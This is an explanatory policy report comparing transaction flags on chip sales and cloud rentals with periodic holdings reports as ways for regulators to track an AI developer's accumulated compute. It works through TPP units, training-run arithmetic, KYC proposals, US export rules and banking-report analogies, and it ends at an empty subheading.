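# Tracking a developer's accumulated AI compute: flags on chip and cloud transactions compared with periodic reports

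## What accumulated AI compute is and how it is counted

Training and running a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". A developer's accumulated compute is all the specialised chips it can use at a given date, whether owned or rented. The developer can build up that stock through dozens of purchases and rental contracts with different sellers in different countries, without any single deal standing out. A regulator has two obvious ways to find the total. It can require a notice, or transaction flag, whenever a purchase or rental meets some criterion such as size, and then add up the notices. Or it can require a position report, which states what a developer holds, on a fixed schedule. Either way, someone must first decide which chips to count, in what unit, on which date, and toward whose total.

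### From the chip to the developer

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison, and Google's TPU is another example. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, defines the larger units. A node is a single computer that may contain several accelerators. Linked nodes that work on the same task form a cluster, and a data centre is the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. In 2024 the largest training runs used tens of thousands of accelerators, which had to be close together.

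Facilities on that scale cost so much to build that many developers rent. Cloud customers log in remotely and pay for nodes by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months. A developer can also rent an entire data centre, as Anthropic has done by contracting to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. An inventory of chips by owner would list those in Colossus 1 under SpaceXAI, although Anthropic is using them.

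Information about who holds which chips is spread across the supply chain. The chip designer knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, but its direct customer is often a server maker or distributor, so it knows less about where the chips go after the first resale. The server maker knows who bought the finished machines and where it shipped them. The data-centre operator knows which machines it houses and how much electricity they draw, but if it only rents space to a cloud company, it may not know who uses them. US export rules now require a seller of advanced chips to a foreign data centre to obtain information about how that data centre checks its own customers (National Law Review, 2026).

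Apart from the developer, the cloud provider has the most detailed records. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already collect names, billing addresses and payment details, the hardware each customer requested and the hours it ran, and cluster-level readings such as power consumption and network traffic. Some also record how heavily each accelerator is used. Customers can fake much of the identity information, so a regulator could trust it less than the record of hardware and hours, which the provider generates itself for billing and a customer can hardly alter. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they cannot directly tell which model a customer is training. Each provider also sees only what the customer rents from it.

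Only the developer can list, in the ordinary course of business, all of its own chips and every rental from every supplier. It also has the most to gain from a wrong count.

### Why a regulator would want the total

Several laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (single multiplications or additions). The model's provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the law takes effect on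 1 January 2027. In both states, the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The 10^26 threshold may also become federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House that would cover only developers that train models above that threshold. The bill would also restrict what states may add, although one of its sponsors is rewriting it so that stronger state rules survive. The state laws stand for now, and the main federal attempts to override them have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

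These laws use compute as a proxy for danger, though whether it is a good one is disputed, and they leave most of the counting to the developer. New York's count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run has ended. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises firms to prepare a memorandum recording their "computing assumptions", revenue and connections to the state. The duties the article lists do not include reporting how many accelerators the firm holds. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may become less reliable as developers' incentives to obscure the results grow.

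A regulator that knew a developer's computing capacity could test the developer's claims about the size of its training runs from outside. For example, a firm with 3,000 H100s cannot have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in three months, however efficiently it uses them. The regulator would also have reason to question a firm that has 100,000 H100s but reports no run above 10^25 FLOP.

Export controls are another reason to count accumulated compute. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but it does not ban all such sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Sales restrictions are less effective if the same companies can rent the chips, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes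 how they did so through data centres outside China, some of them in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide such companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, as summarised in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because this limit is on a total, applying it requires adding up the processing performance provided to those companies.

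A developer must order, install and connect tens of thousands of accelerators before it can begin a very large training run. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers a firm that has started a run and intends to cross the compute threshold, but not a firm that is still buying chips. A regulator that tracks accumulated compute therefore gets its warning months earlier than one that relies on that definition.

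### Capacity and use

Compute capacity is the rate at which chips can perform operations, measured in operations per second, while compute use is the total they have performed, measured in operations or, more roughly, in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Accumulated capacity is still a rate, like a power station's capacity in megawatts, whereas use is like the megawatt-hours the station has generated.

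People who write about AI thresholds switch easily between capacity and use, and some rules test both. One example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Heim and colleagues, it required firms to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking between its machines, which is a test of capacity. It also required cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is a test of use.

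Neither measure replaces the other. If a developer trains a model partly with one cloud provider and then continues with a second, each provider can see a total below the legal threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that providers should also record the rate, since a customer running at the speed of a reportable training run stands out even if its total with that provider stays low. Capacity alone, however, cannot show whether a developer's chips trained one large model or twenty small ones, answered customers' queries, or sat idle. It does set an upper limit on any training run, which cannot use more operations than the developer's whole stock of chips could have performed in the time available.

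### The units

Counting chips works badly because chips differ so much in speed. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which starts from the manufacturer's peak figure:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (in trillions per second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so it counts as two operations, hence the factor of two. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. The H100 performs 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that gives 989.5 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832.

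Multiplying by the bit length puts arithmetic of different precision on one scale, since a chip can typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 8 bits, 1,979 trillion operations per second also comes to 15,832.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of a group of chips. H100-equivalents express the same quantity in a form that is easier to read, with each chip's rating divided by the H100's. The ratings and the counts in the last column come from the National Law Review, and the H100-equivalents are calculated from those ratings.

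| Hardware | TPP per unit | H100-equivalents | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 164 | 5 |

A regulator that set its threshold at 750 chips when the H100 was current would now let through more than three times as much computing power if the buyer chose B300s. It would also be looking for the wrong hardware, because 12 million TPP fills 95 eight-chip servers with H100s but fits in five racks with B200s.

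TPP measures peak speed and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two stocks of chips with equal aggregate TPP can differ a good deal in what they can train. (The 2023 executive order attached its networking condition to the capacity test.) TPP can also overstate a newer chip's value for training at 16 bits, because the chip may owe its high rating to very fast 4-bit arithmetic and be little better than its predecessor at 16 bits. TPP is still usable, but a regulator has to publish one conversion table and require every company to use it, or their filings will not be comparable.

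### From capacity to operations

Getting from a stock of chips to a legal threshold takes one formula, which Heim and colleagues describe as an estimate that providers could make from billing data alone:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips deliver. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, other chips and repairs. The examples here assume 40%, which is a round number, not a measurement.

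Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. One H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second, and so about 3.1 × 10^21 over the ninety days. From there:

- 758 H100s, just over 12 million TPP, yield about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's line and about a fortieth of California's and New York's.
- 10^25 operations need about 3,250 H100s.
- 10^26 operations need about 32,500 H100s, or roughly 70 million chip-hours.

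The 758 chips would take ten and a half years to reach 10^26. The export threshold and the training thresholds are therefore far apart, and a system built to detect one could easily be useless for detecting the other.

At 34% utilisation, the number of H100s needed for 10^26 operations rises from 32,500 to about 38,000. Heim and colleagues put the requirement at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at the same utilisation. The formula would give their figure if the peak speed were about 630 trillion operations per second instead of the speed used here. They don't state a peak speed, so the reader can't tell what explains the difference. A regulator would have the same problem with any filing that gave a total without the precision, peak speed and utilisation behind it.

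The formula also helps in judging thresholds. The executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer that took 90 days could do the same work with a third of the chips, without having to file a cluster report. Heim and colleagues also argued that the threshold was too high to capture every cluster capable of training a frontier model.

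A provider can improve on the assumed utilisation by measuring it. Accelerators contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and power draw gives a rougher indication. Heim and colleagues call this estimate "empirical" and the one based on hardware and hours "theoretical". The theoretical estimate is mostly enough for tracking a developer's stock, because the aim is to know what the developer could do.

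### The running balance

A stock changes only when something enters or leaves it. In H100-equivalents or in TPP:

closing capacity = opening capacity + purchases + rentals begun − sales − retirements − rentals ended

Suppose a developer starts a quarter with 20,000 H100-equivalents. It buys 3,000, starts renting 10,000, retires 1,500 old ones and lets a contract for 4,000 lapse, so it ends the quarter with 27,500. A regulator that heard about only the purchase and the new rental would count 33,000, which is a fifth too high. Because each quarter's closing figure is the next quarter's opening figure, the error stays in the total until somebody checks it against the actual chips.

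Purchase notices cover only the chips each developer adds after a regulator starts collecting them. They can't supply the opening figure, which is the number of chips the developer already has, so someone has to declare or count those chips separately.

A developer could count a purchase when it signs the contract, when the chips arrive or when they first run, and these dates may be months apart. If it leases its own chips to another company, it should subtract them for the length of the lease so that both companies don't report the same hardware.

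The equation also shows that the stock can keep growing under a cap on additions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government suspended that May and formally rescinded in November 2026, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to the National Law Review. That is about 1,700 H100s. A customer that took its full allowance every year would have held close to 6,800 H100s after four years, twice the number needed to reach the EU threshold in 90 days.

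### When a filing goes in, and what it records

The usual contrast between transaction flags and periodic reports combines two independent decisions. A regulator must decide whether a party files when an event occurs or on a set date, and whether the filing records a transaction or a balance. These choices give four kinds of filing.

| | Records a transaction | Records a balance |
|---|---|---|
| **Filed on an event** | A seller files a notice on the day it ships 1,000 H100s to one buyer. | A developer files its total within two weeks of first passing 50,000 H100-equivalents. |
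| **Filed on a date** | A cloud provider files a list, on the first of each month, of every rental that began or ended in the month before. | A developer files, every quarter, the capacity it held on the quarter's last day. |

The examples are invented, but some are close to real rules. The EU's two-week notice is an event-driven filing about a running total, though the total is of operations used rather than capacity held. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers, which would be date-driven.

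People tend to blame a method for a fault that comes from only one of two decisions, when parties file or what they record. Delay depends on when they file, so a build-up can go unreported for almost three months with a quarterly list of transactions as well as with a quarterly report. If parties record transactions, the regulator has to work out the balance itself, whether notices arrive one at a time or in a monthly batch. To do that, it also needs the opening balance and any later reductions.

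Who can file a report also depends on what it must contain. Sellers and cloud providers can report their own transactions, but only the developer can report its balance, because they don't see what it gets elsewhere. A regulator that asks for balances therefore has to rely on the party it is trying to check. It can instead collect transaction reports from sellers and cloud providers, but then it must add up the total itself.

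The event-driven balance is the combination people most often overlook. It requires very few filings, and each arrives when it matters. But a regulator that has heard nothing from a developer cannot tell whether the firm is well below 50,000, is at 49,000 and growing quickly, or has already passed the threshold without reporting it.

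## Flagging individual purchases and rentals

Sellers and cloud providers already record most of what a transaction flag would contain, because they need it for billing. Adding the flags up into a reliable total is harder, because the total depends on what counts as a new transaction, which purchases the filer has to combine, and whether anyone reports the end of a rental.

### How a flag works

Suppose a rule requires cloud providers to report any rental of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more within 15 days of signature. On 3 March, a provider signs a contract to rent 2,000 H100s to a developer from 1 April to 30 September. The rental is above the threshold and the 15 days run from signature, so the provider must report it by 18 March.

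A regulator could choose a different event. Signing the contract gives the most warning, but some deals fall through, which leaves the regulator counting chips that nobody received. Delivery is more certain but comes later. The criterion doesn't have to be size, either. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, told sellers that supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that would train models for firms headquartered in China was a warning sign of possible military use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes this criterion, which has no minimum number of chips.

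It is usually better for the seller to file the notice, because it has the invoice and, unlike the buyer, gains little by understating how much compute one customer holds. The seller does, however, want to close the sale. Requiring the notice before delivery lets the regulator stop a shipment rather than only record it.

For the March rental, a useful notice would give:

- the customer's legal name, registration number and owners
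- the type and number of chips, and their aggregate TPP (31.7 million)
- the data centre where the chips are
- the start and end dates
- whether the contract adds capacity or renews an earlier one
- the stated purpose

Each notice records only one rental, so the regulator then has to match the customer to any earlier notices, add the new capacity to the customer's running total, and compare the total with the level that triggers a closer look. If the total is above that level, an official can ask the developer what the chips are for.

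### Egan and Heim's chip-hour threshold

A rule based on the size of each order misses a customer who starts small and keeps renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a criterion based on each customer's cumulative use instead. US cloud providers would tally the operations each customer had performed and, before the total passed a set threshold, would have to carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who the customer is and who owns it.

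Providers can calculate the tally from the chip-hours they bill. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. Only a handful of models would have reached it. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the customers affected would have had the resources to handle some paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry, and might lower it as better algorithms got more out of each operation or raise it as society became better at handling the risks.

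If a customer's eventual needs are unclear, the provider would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access.

The faster the customer computes, the less time passes between those warnings and the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, or about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, the warnings would come at 35 million and 56 million H100-hours.

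| H100s rented | Day of 50% warning | Day of 80% warning | Day customer reaches 10^26 | Days left after 80% warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146 | 234 | 292 | 58 |
| 32,500 | 45 | 72 | 90 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 23 | 29 | 6 |

Warnings set as percentages give a provider the least notice about its largest customer, which a regulator would presumably care about most. The provider could fix this by setting the warnings in days instead, based on the customer's current rate of use.

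Egan and Heim concede that it is hard to tell in advance which customers will cross the threshold, because a customer's total only becomes clear as it uses the chips. They think this matters less in practice. Chips were scarce, so anyone who wanted thousands of them had to ask early. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which already checks that the customer can pay. They also expected most customers to be far below the threshold, a few far above it, and hardly any in between.

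That last expectation is the weakest part of the argument. A customer that runs 8,000 H100s for a year also uses about 70 million chip-hours, and it might spend all of them answering queries with a model somebody else trained. Egan and Heim's proposal doesn't cover running finished models, but a chip-hour bill doesn't distinguish that from training. They suggest that how a customer's chips are networked could help distinguish the two. They also note that a project can use two to four times as much compute as its final training run because of experiments along the way. A customer could therefore cross the threshold with a model whose final training run used only a quarter of that amount. The tally can still be a useful prompt for questions, but it is a poor estimate of the size of any one model.

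The checks follow banking practice. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identities of the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. It would verify these against government registries, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would keep watching for changes, such as a new contract that took the customer over the threshold or an order too large for the stated project. It would keep a record of each decision to provide or refuse compute above the threshold.

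Providers would report a customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile, which officials would define. Possible signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. An established American developer with known owners and an ordinary order might show none of these signs, in which case its provider would check it and keep the records but report nothing. The scheme would therefore be better for finding suspicious customers than for measuring how much compute each developer has. To get totals from it, the government would have to require a report on every customer above the threshold or inspect the providers' records.

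### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

Egan and Heim suggested building their scheme on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The order directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of people who opened accounts, as a defence against foreign hackers. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers' training runs.

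In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Providers would have had to set up a programme to identify foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have had to flag individual transactions. If a provider knew of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking, it would have had 15 days to report the customer and the training run. Commerce would have defined which models counted, and could have changed the definition as the technology developed.

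The identity checks would have covered foreign customers of every size, including those renting a single ordinary server, while the reports would have covered very few. Neither would have covered American customers, so the proposal could not have produced a total for a domestic developer.

The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. That month, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which contained the instruction behind the training-run reports. He left in place his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks.

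### A yearly allowance for each buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to tracking a total by giving each buyer a yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s). The allowance, called the Low Processing Performance exception, was one of several exceptions to the rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It did not cover buyers located or headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and sellers could not use it for sales through distributors.

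The limit applied to everything a buyer received under the exception, from all sellers together. A buyer could use as many sellers and shipments as it liked, provided it stayed within the total. Before each export, the seller had to obtain a signed certificate that the buyer had not yet received its full allowance. The government would then have received three kinds of notice:

| Notice | Who files it | When |
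|---|---|---|
| Copy of the buyer's certificate | Seller | Within 30 days after the export |
| Notice of a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) | Seller | Before the export |
| Notice that the buyer has received its full 26.9 million TPP | Buyer | On receipt of the shipment that uses up the allowance |

This design handles one kind of splitting well. A buyer could have taken its whole allowance in nine shipments of just under 3 million TPP each without triggering any advance notice, but each shipment would still have produced a certificate and counted towards the limit.

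The details are less convincing. The prescribed certificate required a general description of the goods and their export classification, but had no space for the quantity. BIS would have learned that a shipment had taken place, but would have had to find the number of chips elsewhere to calculate a total.

The explanation that accompanied the rule also described a stricter certificate than the rule required. In the explanation, the buyer would certify that the new shipment would not take it over the limit, but the rule's wording covered only what the buyer had already received. A buyer that had received 26 million TPP could truthfully have signed the rule's version before taking delivery of another 10 million, even though that shipment would have put it over the limit.

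The two texts also differ on who counts as the buyer. The explanation refers to the entity that owns the chips, while the rule refers to the ultimate parent. If each subsidiary had its own allowance, a group with ten subsidiaries could have received about 17,000 H100s a year instead of 1,700.

Even the annual limit had a gap, because the count restarted every January. A buyer could have received 1,700 H100s at the end of December and another 1,700 in early January. Together, those 3,400 chips could reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in 90 days. The count also left out chips the buyer had acquired under a licence, owned before 2025 or rented, so it measured how much of the allowance the buyer had used rather than how many chips the buyer held.

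These terms were never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a later government statement that the rule "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule that rescinded it also removed the Low Processing Performance exception by name.

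### What banks' cash reports show

Transaction reporting has a much longer history in banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) within 15 days. Each report identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone that person was acting for.

Banks must also treat several deposits on one business day as a single deposit if they know the deposits are by or for the same person. A customer who pays in $4,000 at one branch in the morning and $7,000 at another in the afternoon triggers a report for $11,000. If the same customer pays in $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, the bank does not have to combine the deposits or file a cash report.

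Egan and Heim describe how regulators failed to enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and how few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, many more banks began filing, and their customers began splitting deposits across accounts and days to stay below $10,000. An AI regulator might see the same sequence. In the early years of a flagging system, a developer might have no notices only because its suppliers don't file.

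In 1986 Congress responded by making structuring a crime, so splitting a transaction to avoid a report is illegal even if the money was obtained legally. Egan and Heim mistakenly date the offence to the PATRIOT Act of 2001. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid a casino debt with cheques that he bought for just under $10,000 each at different banks. The Supreme Court held that the government must also prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that extra requirement later the same year.

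Suspicious-activity reports cover some of what the fixed threshold misses. A bank generally has to file one when it suspects that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve illegal funds or an attempt to evade reporting, and it must not tell the customer. Those two $9,000 deposits could lead to a report, especially if the customer made them every week. But these reports depend on each bank's judgement. A bank risks a penalty for failing to file and hardly anything for filing without good reason, so it files when in doubt.

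FinCEN received nearly 21 million cash reports and about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. According to Egan and Heim, the 2024 federal budget allocated FinCEN $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. At more than 70,000 reports per employee per year, officials cannot read most of them. Investigators search the database when they already have a name. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law-enforcement agencies had looked at only a small share of the cash reports. The rest may still be useful, since nobody knows in advance which name an investigator will need, and the reports may deter some people from using banks at all. But such limited use is a poor result if the aim is early warning. Filers also bear most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions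 in 2022, though this covers all their work against financial crime.

Cash reports are good evidence of how people behave around a reporting threshold. They were never meant to show how much cash anyone holds, so they don't show that a regulator can build a running balance from notices. The one-day window would also be too short to be useful for chips, which developers buy over months. However, there are far fewer large chip buyers than bank customers, so an AI regulator could read a much larger share of the reports it receives.

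### Setting the threshold

A developer that wants 32,500 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days, could split the order into 33 purchases of 985. If the rule requires a notice for each purchase of 1,000 chips or more, none of these would trigger one. A threshold of 100 chips would catch them all, but it would also require a notice whenever a university or hospital buys 13 ordinary eight-chip servers.

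Whether that is too many notices depends on what the regulator does with them. A computer can add up a million small purchases if the customers' names match, but officials can't investigate that many. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for filing and a much higher one, based on each buyer's running total, for human review. A university with 104 chips would appear in the database, but officials wouldn't contact it. But sellers would still have to file all those notices, and a misspelt name or an unrecognised subsidiary could make a large total look like several small ones.

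Risk criteria are the other way to reduce the number, and they produce false alarms of their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that sellers make 20,000 sizeable sales a year, and 200 of them belong to build-ups the regulator would want to examine. If a risk profile flags 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the regulator would receive 180 useful notices and 990 false alarms, so about 15% of its notices would be useful. That may be a tolerable workload, and it is far better than reading all 20,000. But the 20 missed sales would probably include those to the buyers who had tried hardest to look ordinary. A profile also works badly for a regulator that wants to know the holdings of every large developer, because most large developers have nothing suspicious about them.

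Splitting is easier to counter if the rule adds up purchases over time. Suppose that a seller must file a notice when a customer's purchases over the previous twelve months pass 1,000 H100-equivalents, and again at each further 1,000. The developer's second purchase of 985 would trigger the first notice, and its 33rd would trigger the 32nd. The rolling twelve-month window also removes the January reset in the Diffusion Rule. A buyer could still avoid notices by taking 999 a year, but it would need more than 32 years to collect 32,500, by which time the first chips would be obsolete.

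But each seller can only add up its own sales. If the developer bought 985 chips from each of 33 sellers, none of them would have to file. The Diffusion Rule tried to solve this by making the buyer certify its total, but that relies on the buyer telling the truth. To catch buyers who lie, the regulator has to pool notices of small sales from many sellers, or the sellers have to compare customers. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rival cloud providers. They suggest official guidance or new legislation, and cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others.

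A ban on structuring would add a penalty, but it would be hard to apply to chips. A developer has good reasons to buy in stages, because its buildings, power connections and financing also become available in stages, whereas few people have an innocent reason to deposit $9,900 in cash every day. A prosecutor would need emails or testimony to show that the developer chose 985 to avoid a notice. Egan and Heim recommend rewards for whistleblowers, who might supply such evidence. They also suggest government spot checks, which are practical while only a few companies seek so much compute.

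Thresholds also go out of date. Inflation has reduced the real value of $10,000 since the 1970s, so banks have had to report more and more ordinary transactions. Similarly, as chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach a fixed TPP threshold, and 60 B300s would have been enough to trigger the Diffusion Rule's advance notice. Regular reviews can correct this, but if the regulator raises the threshold, it will learn less about small purchases and its new figures won't be comparable with the old ones.

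### Extensions and endings

A small rental can become a large one through extensions, without a new contract. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for three months uses about 4.4 million chip-hours. If it extends the contract to a full year, it uses 17.5 million. Under a rule that covers only new contracts, the regulator would hear about the first three months and then assume that the rental had ended.

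The obvious remedy is to count extensions, expansions and changes of use as events. Egan and Heim's monitoring list includes contract changes that take a customer over the threshold. The November 2026 rule goes further for export controls, since a data centre that begins serving restricted customers may need authorisation for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Each notice must then state what kind of change it reports, because a regulator that mistook three renewals for new rentals would count the same 2,000 chips as 8,000. Customers who pay by the hour have no contract to extend, so the provider would need a trigger based on their use, such as a monthly average above a set number of chips.

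Ending dates matter just as much, because without them the running total can only rise. For rentals, a fairly good solution is to put an expiry date on each notice, after which the regulator removes the chips from the total unless the provider reports an extension. The provider knows when a customer leaves early because it stops billing them, and it can report the exit then, but it may have no incentive to do so. A regulator could require each provider to confirm its open contracts once a year, but that would be a periodic report.

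Purchases are harder to track because a seller that delivered 2,000 chips in 2024 cannot know whether the buyer has since scrapped them, sold them or moved them to another country. Only the owner can report that, and its honesty will depend on what it stands to gain. An owner close to a limit will report every broken chip promptly and may be tempted to report some that still work, while one with nothing to gain may never file a report. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the Diffusion Rule's separate limits on countries and approved data-centre operators excluded chips that had failed or that the holder had lost, moved or resold. Subtracting those chips correctly would still have required someone to know about each loss.

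A regulator could instead assume that chips leave an owner's total after, say, five years. That stops the total from growing forever, but the total will be wrong for any owner that keeps its chips longer or sells them sooner.

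## Periodic reports of what a developer holds

Developers know which of their chips they have sold or scrapped, so a regulator that requires periodic reports of their holdings doesn't have to guess which chips are gone. If a developer recounts its chips for each report, an error in one report doesn't carry over into the next. But each count describes only one day, and the regulator has to trust the developer to report it accurately.

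### How a position report works

Suppose a rule requires every developer with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents to report its capacity as of the last day of each quarter, within 30 days of that date.

A developer must count its own chips to find out whether it has to file, so the regulator again can't be sure what a missing report means. A partial remedy is to require any company that has filed once to keep filing for some time afterwards, even if only to state that it is now below the threshold. A missing report from such a company then means it missed a deadline, but the requirement doesn't help with a developer that has never filed.

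All developers should count on the same date. If developer A counts on 31 March and developer B on 30 April, chips that A sells to B on 15 April appear in both reports, and chips that B sells to A that day appear in neither.

Then the developer has to decide what it "holds". Suppose its own chips, in H100-equivalents, are in these conditions on 31 March:

- 40,000 installed and running
- 6,000 delivered but still in crates
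- 1,000 out for repair
- 5,000 leased to another company

The developer could defend reporting any number of chips from 40,000 to 52,000. The crated chips can't be used for training today, but they might be running in a month. Whether to count rented chips is a similar question on a larger scale.

How the rule treats affiliates can change the reported total even more. Suppose the developer also owns 60% of a subsidiary with 10,000 H100-equivalents and half of a joint venture with 20,000. If the rule counts only majority-owned companies, it adds 10,000. If it counts each company in proportion to the developer's share, it adds 16,000. If it counts all the chips of any company in which the developer holds at least 10%, it adds 30,000. In that last case, the joint venture's other owner would report the same 20,000, and the regulator would have to remove the duplicates.

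The developer has until 30 April to file. By then, chips it installed on 1 January could have been running for almost four months.

A developer may be tempted to file a false report if the penalty is small compared with what it gains. Under the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the US proposal of 2024, someone who wilfully fails to comply with a demand for information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate crime that carries up to five years in prison. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company whose chips cost billions of dollars, but the prospect of prison may worry the person who signs the report, so it makes sense to require a named executive to certify the figures.

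### The quarterly reports proposed in 2024

BIS proposed quarterly reports in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time. It expected the reports to take these companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

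Two kinds of activity would have triggered a report:

- conducting a training run that used more than 10^26 operations
- "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second

Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

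Under the cluster definition, a multiply-accumulate counted as two operations, as in TPP. Companies had to use speeds "without sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation and so doubles its advertised speed. Machines could be connected indirectly, so if machine A had a fast link to B and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

But the definition didn't specify a numerical precision. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only about 50,500 at 8 bits, and some developers do much of their training at 8 bits. Two companies with 75,000 H100s each could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether they had to report.

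The threshold applied to each cluster separately, so a developer with five unconnected clusters of 60,000 H100s would have had 300,000 in total without meeting the cluster test, measured at 16-bit precision. It would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations, which one of those clusters could complete in about 49 days at 40% utilisation. If it had used all five clusters to answer customers' queries, it would not have had to report anything.

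The proposal also did not clearly require companies to report every cluster they held each quarter. Executive Order 14110, which it was meant to carry out, covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. BIS's wording covered acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, which are all events. A company that had already reported a new cluster could arguably have told BIS the next quarter that it had no relevant activities, while still running the cluster. The explanation published with the proposal was broader and asked for any "additions, updates, or changes" to earlier information, which would have included the sale of a cluster. BIS would have had to clarify which of the two it meant.

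#### Dates, plans and follow-up questions

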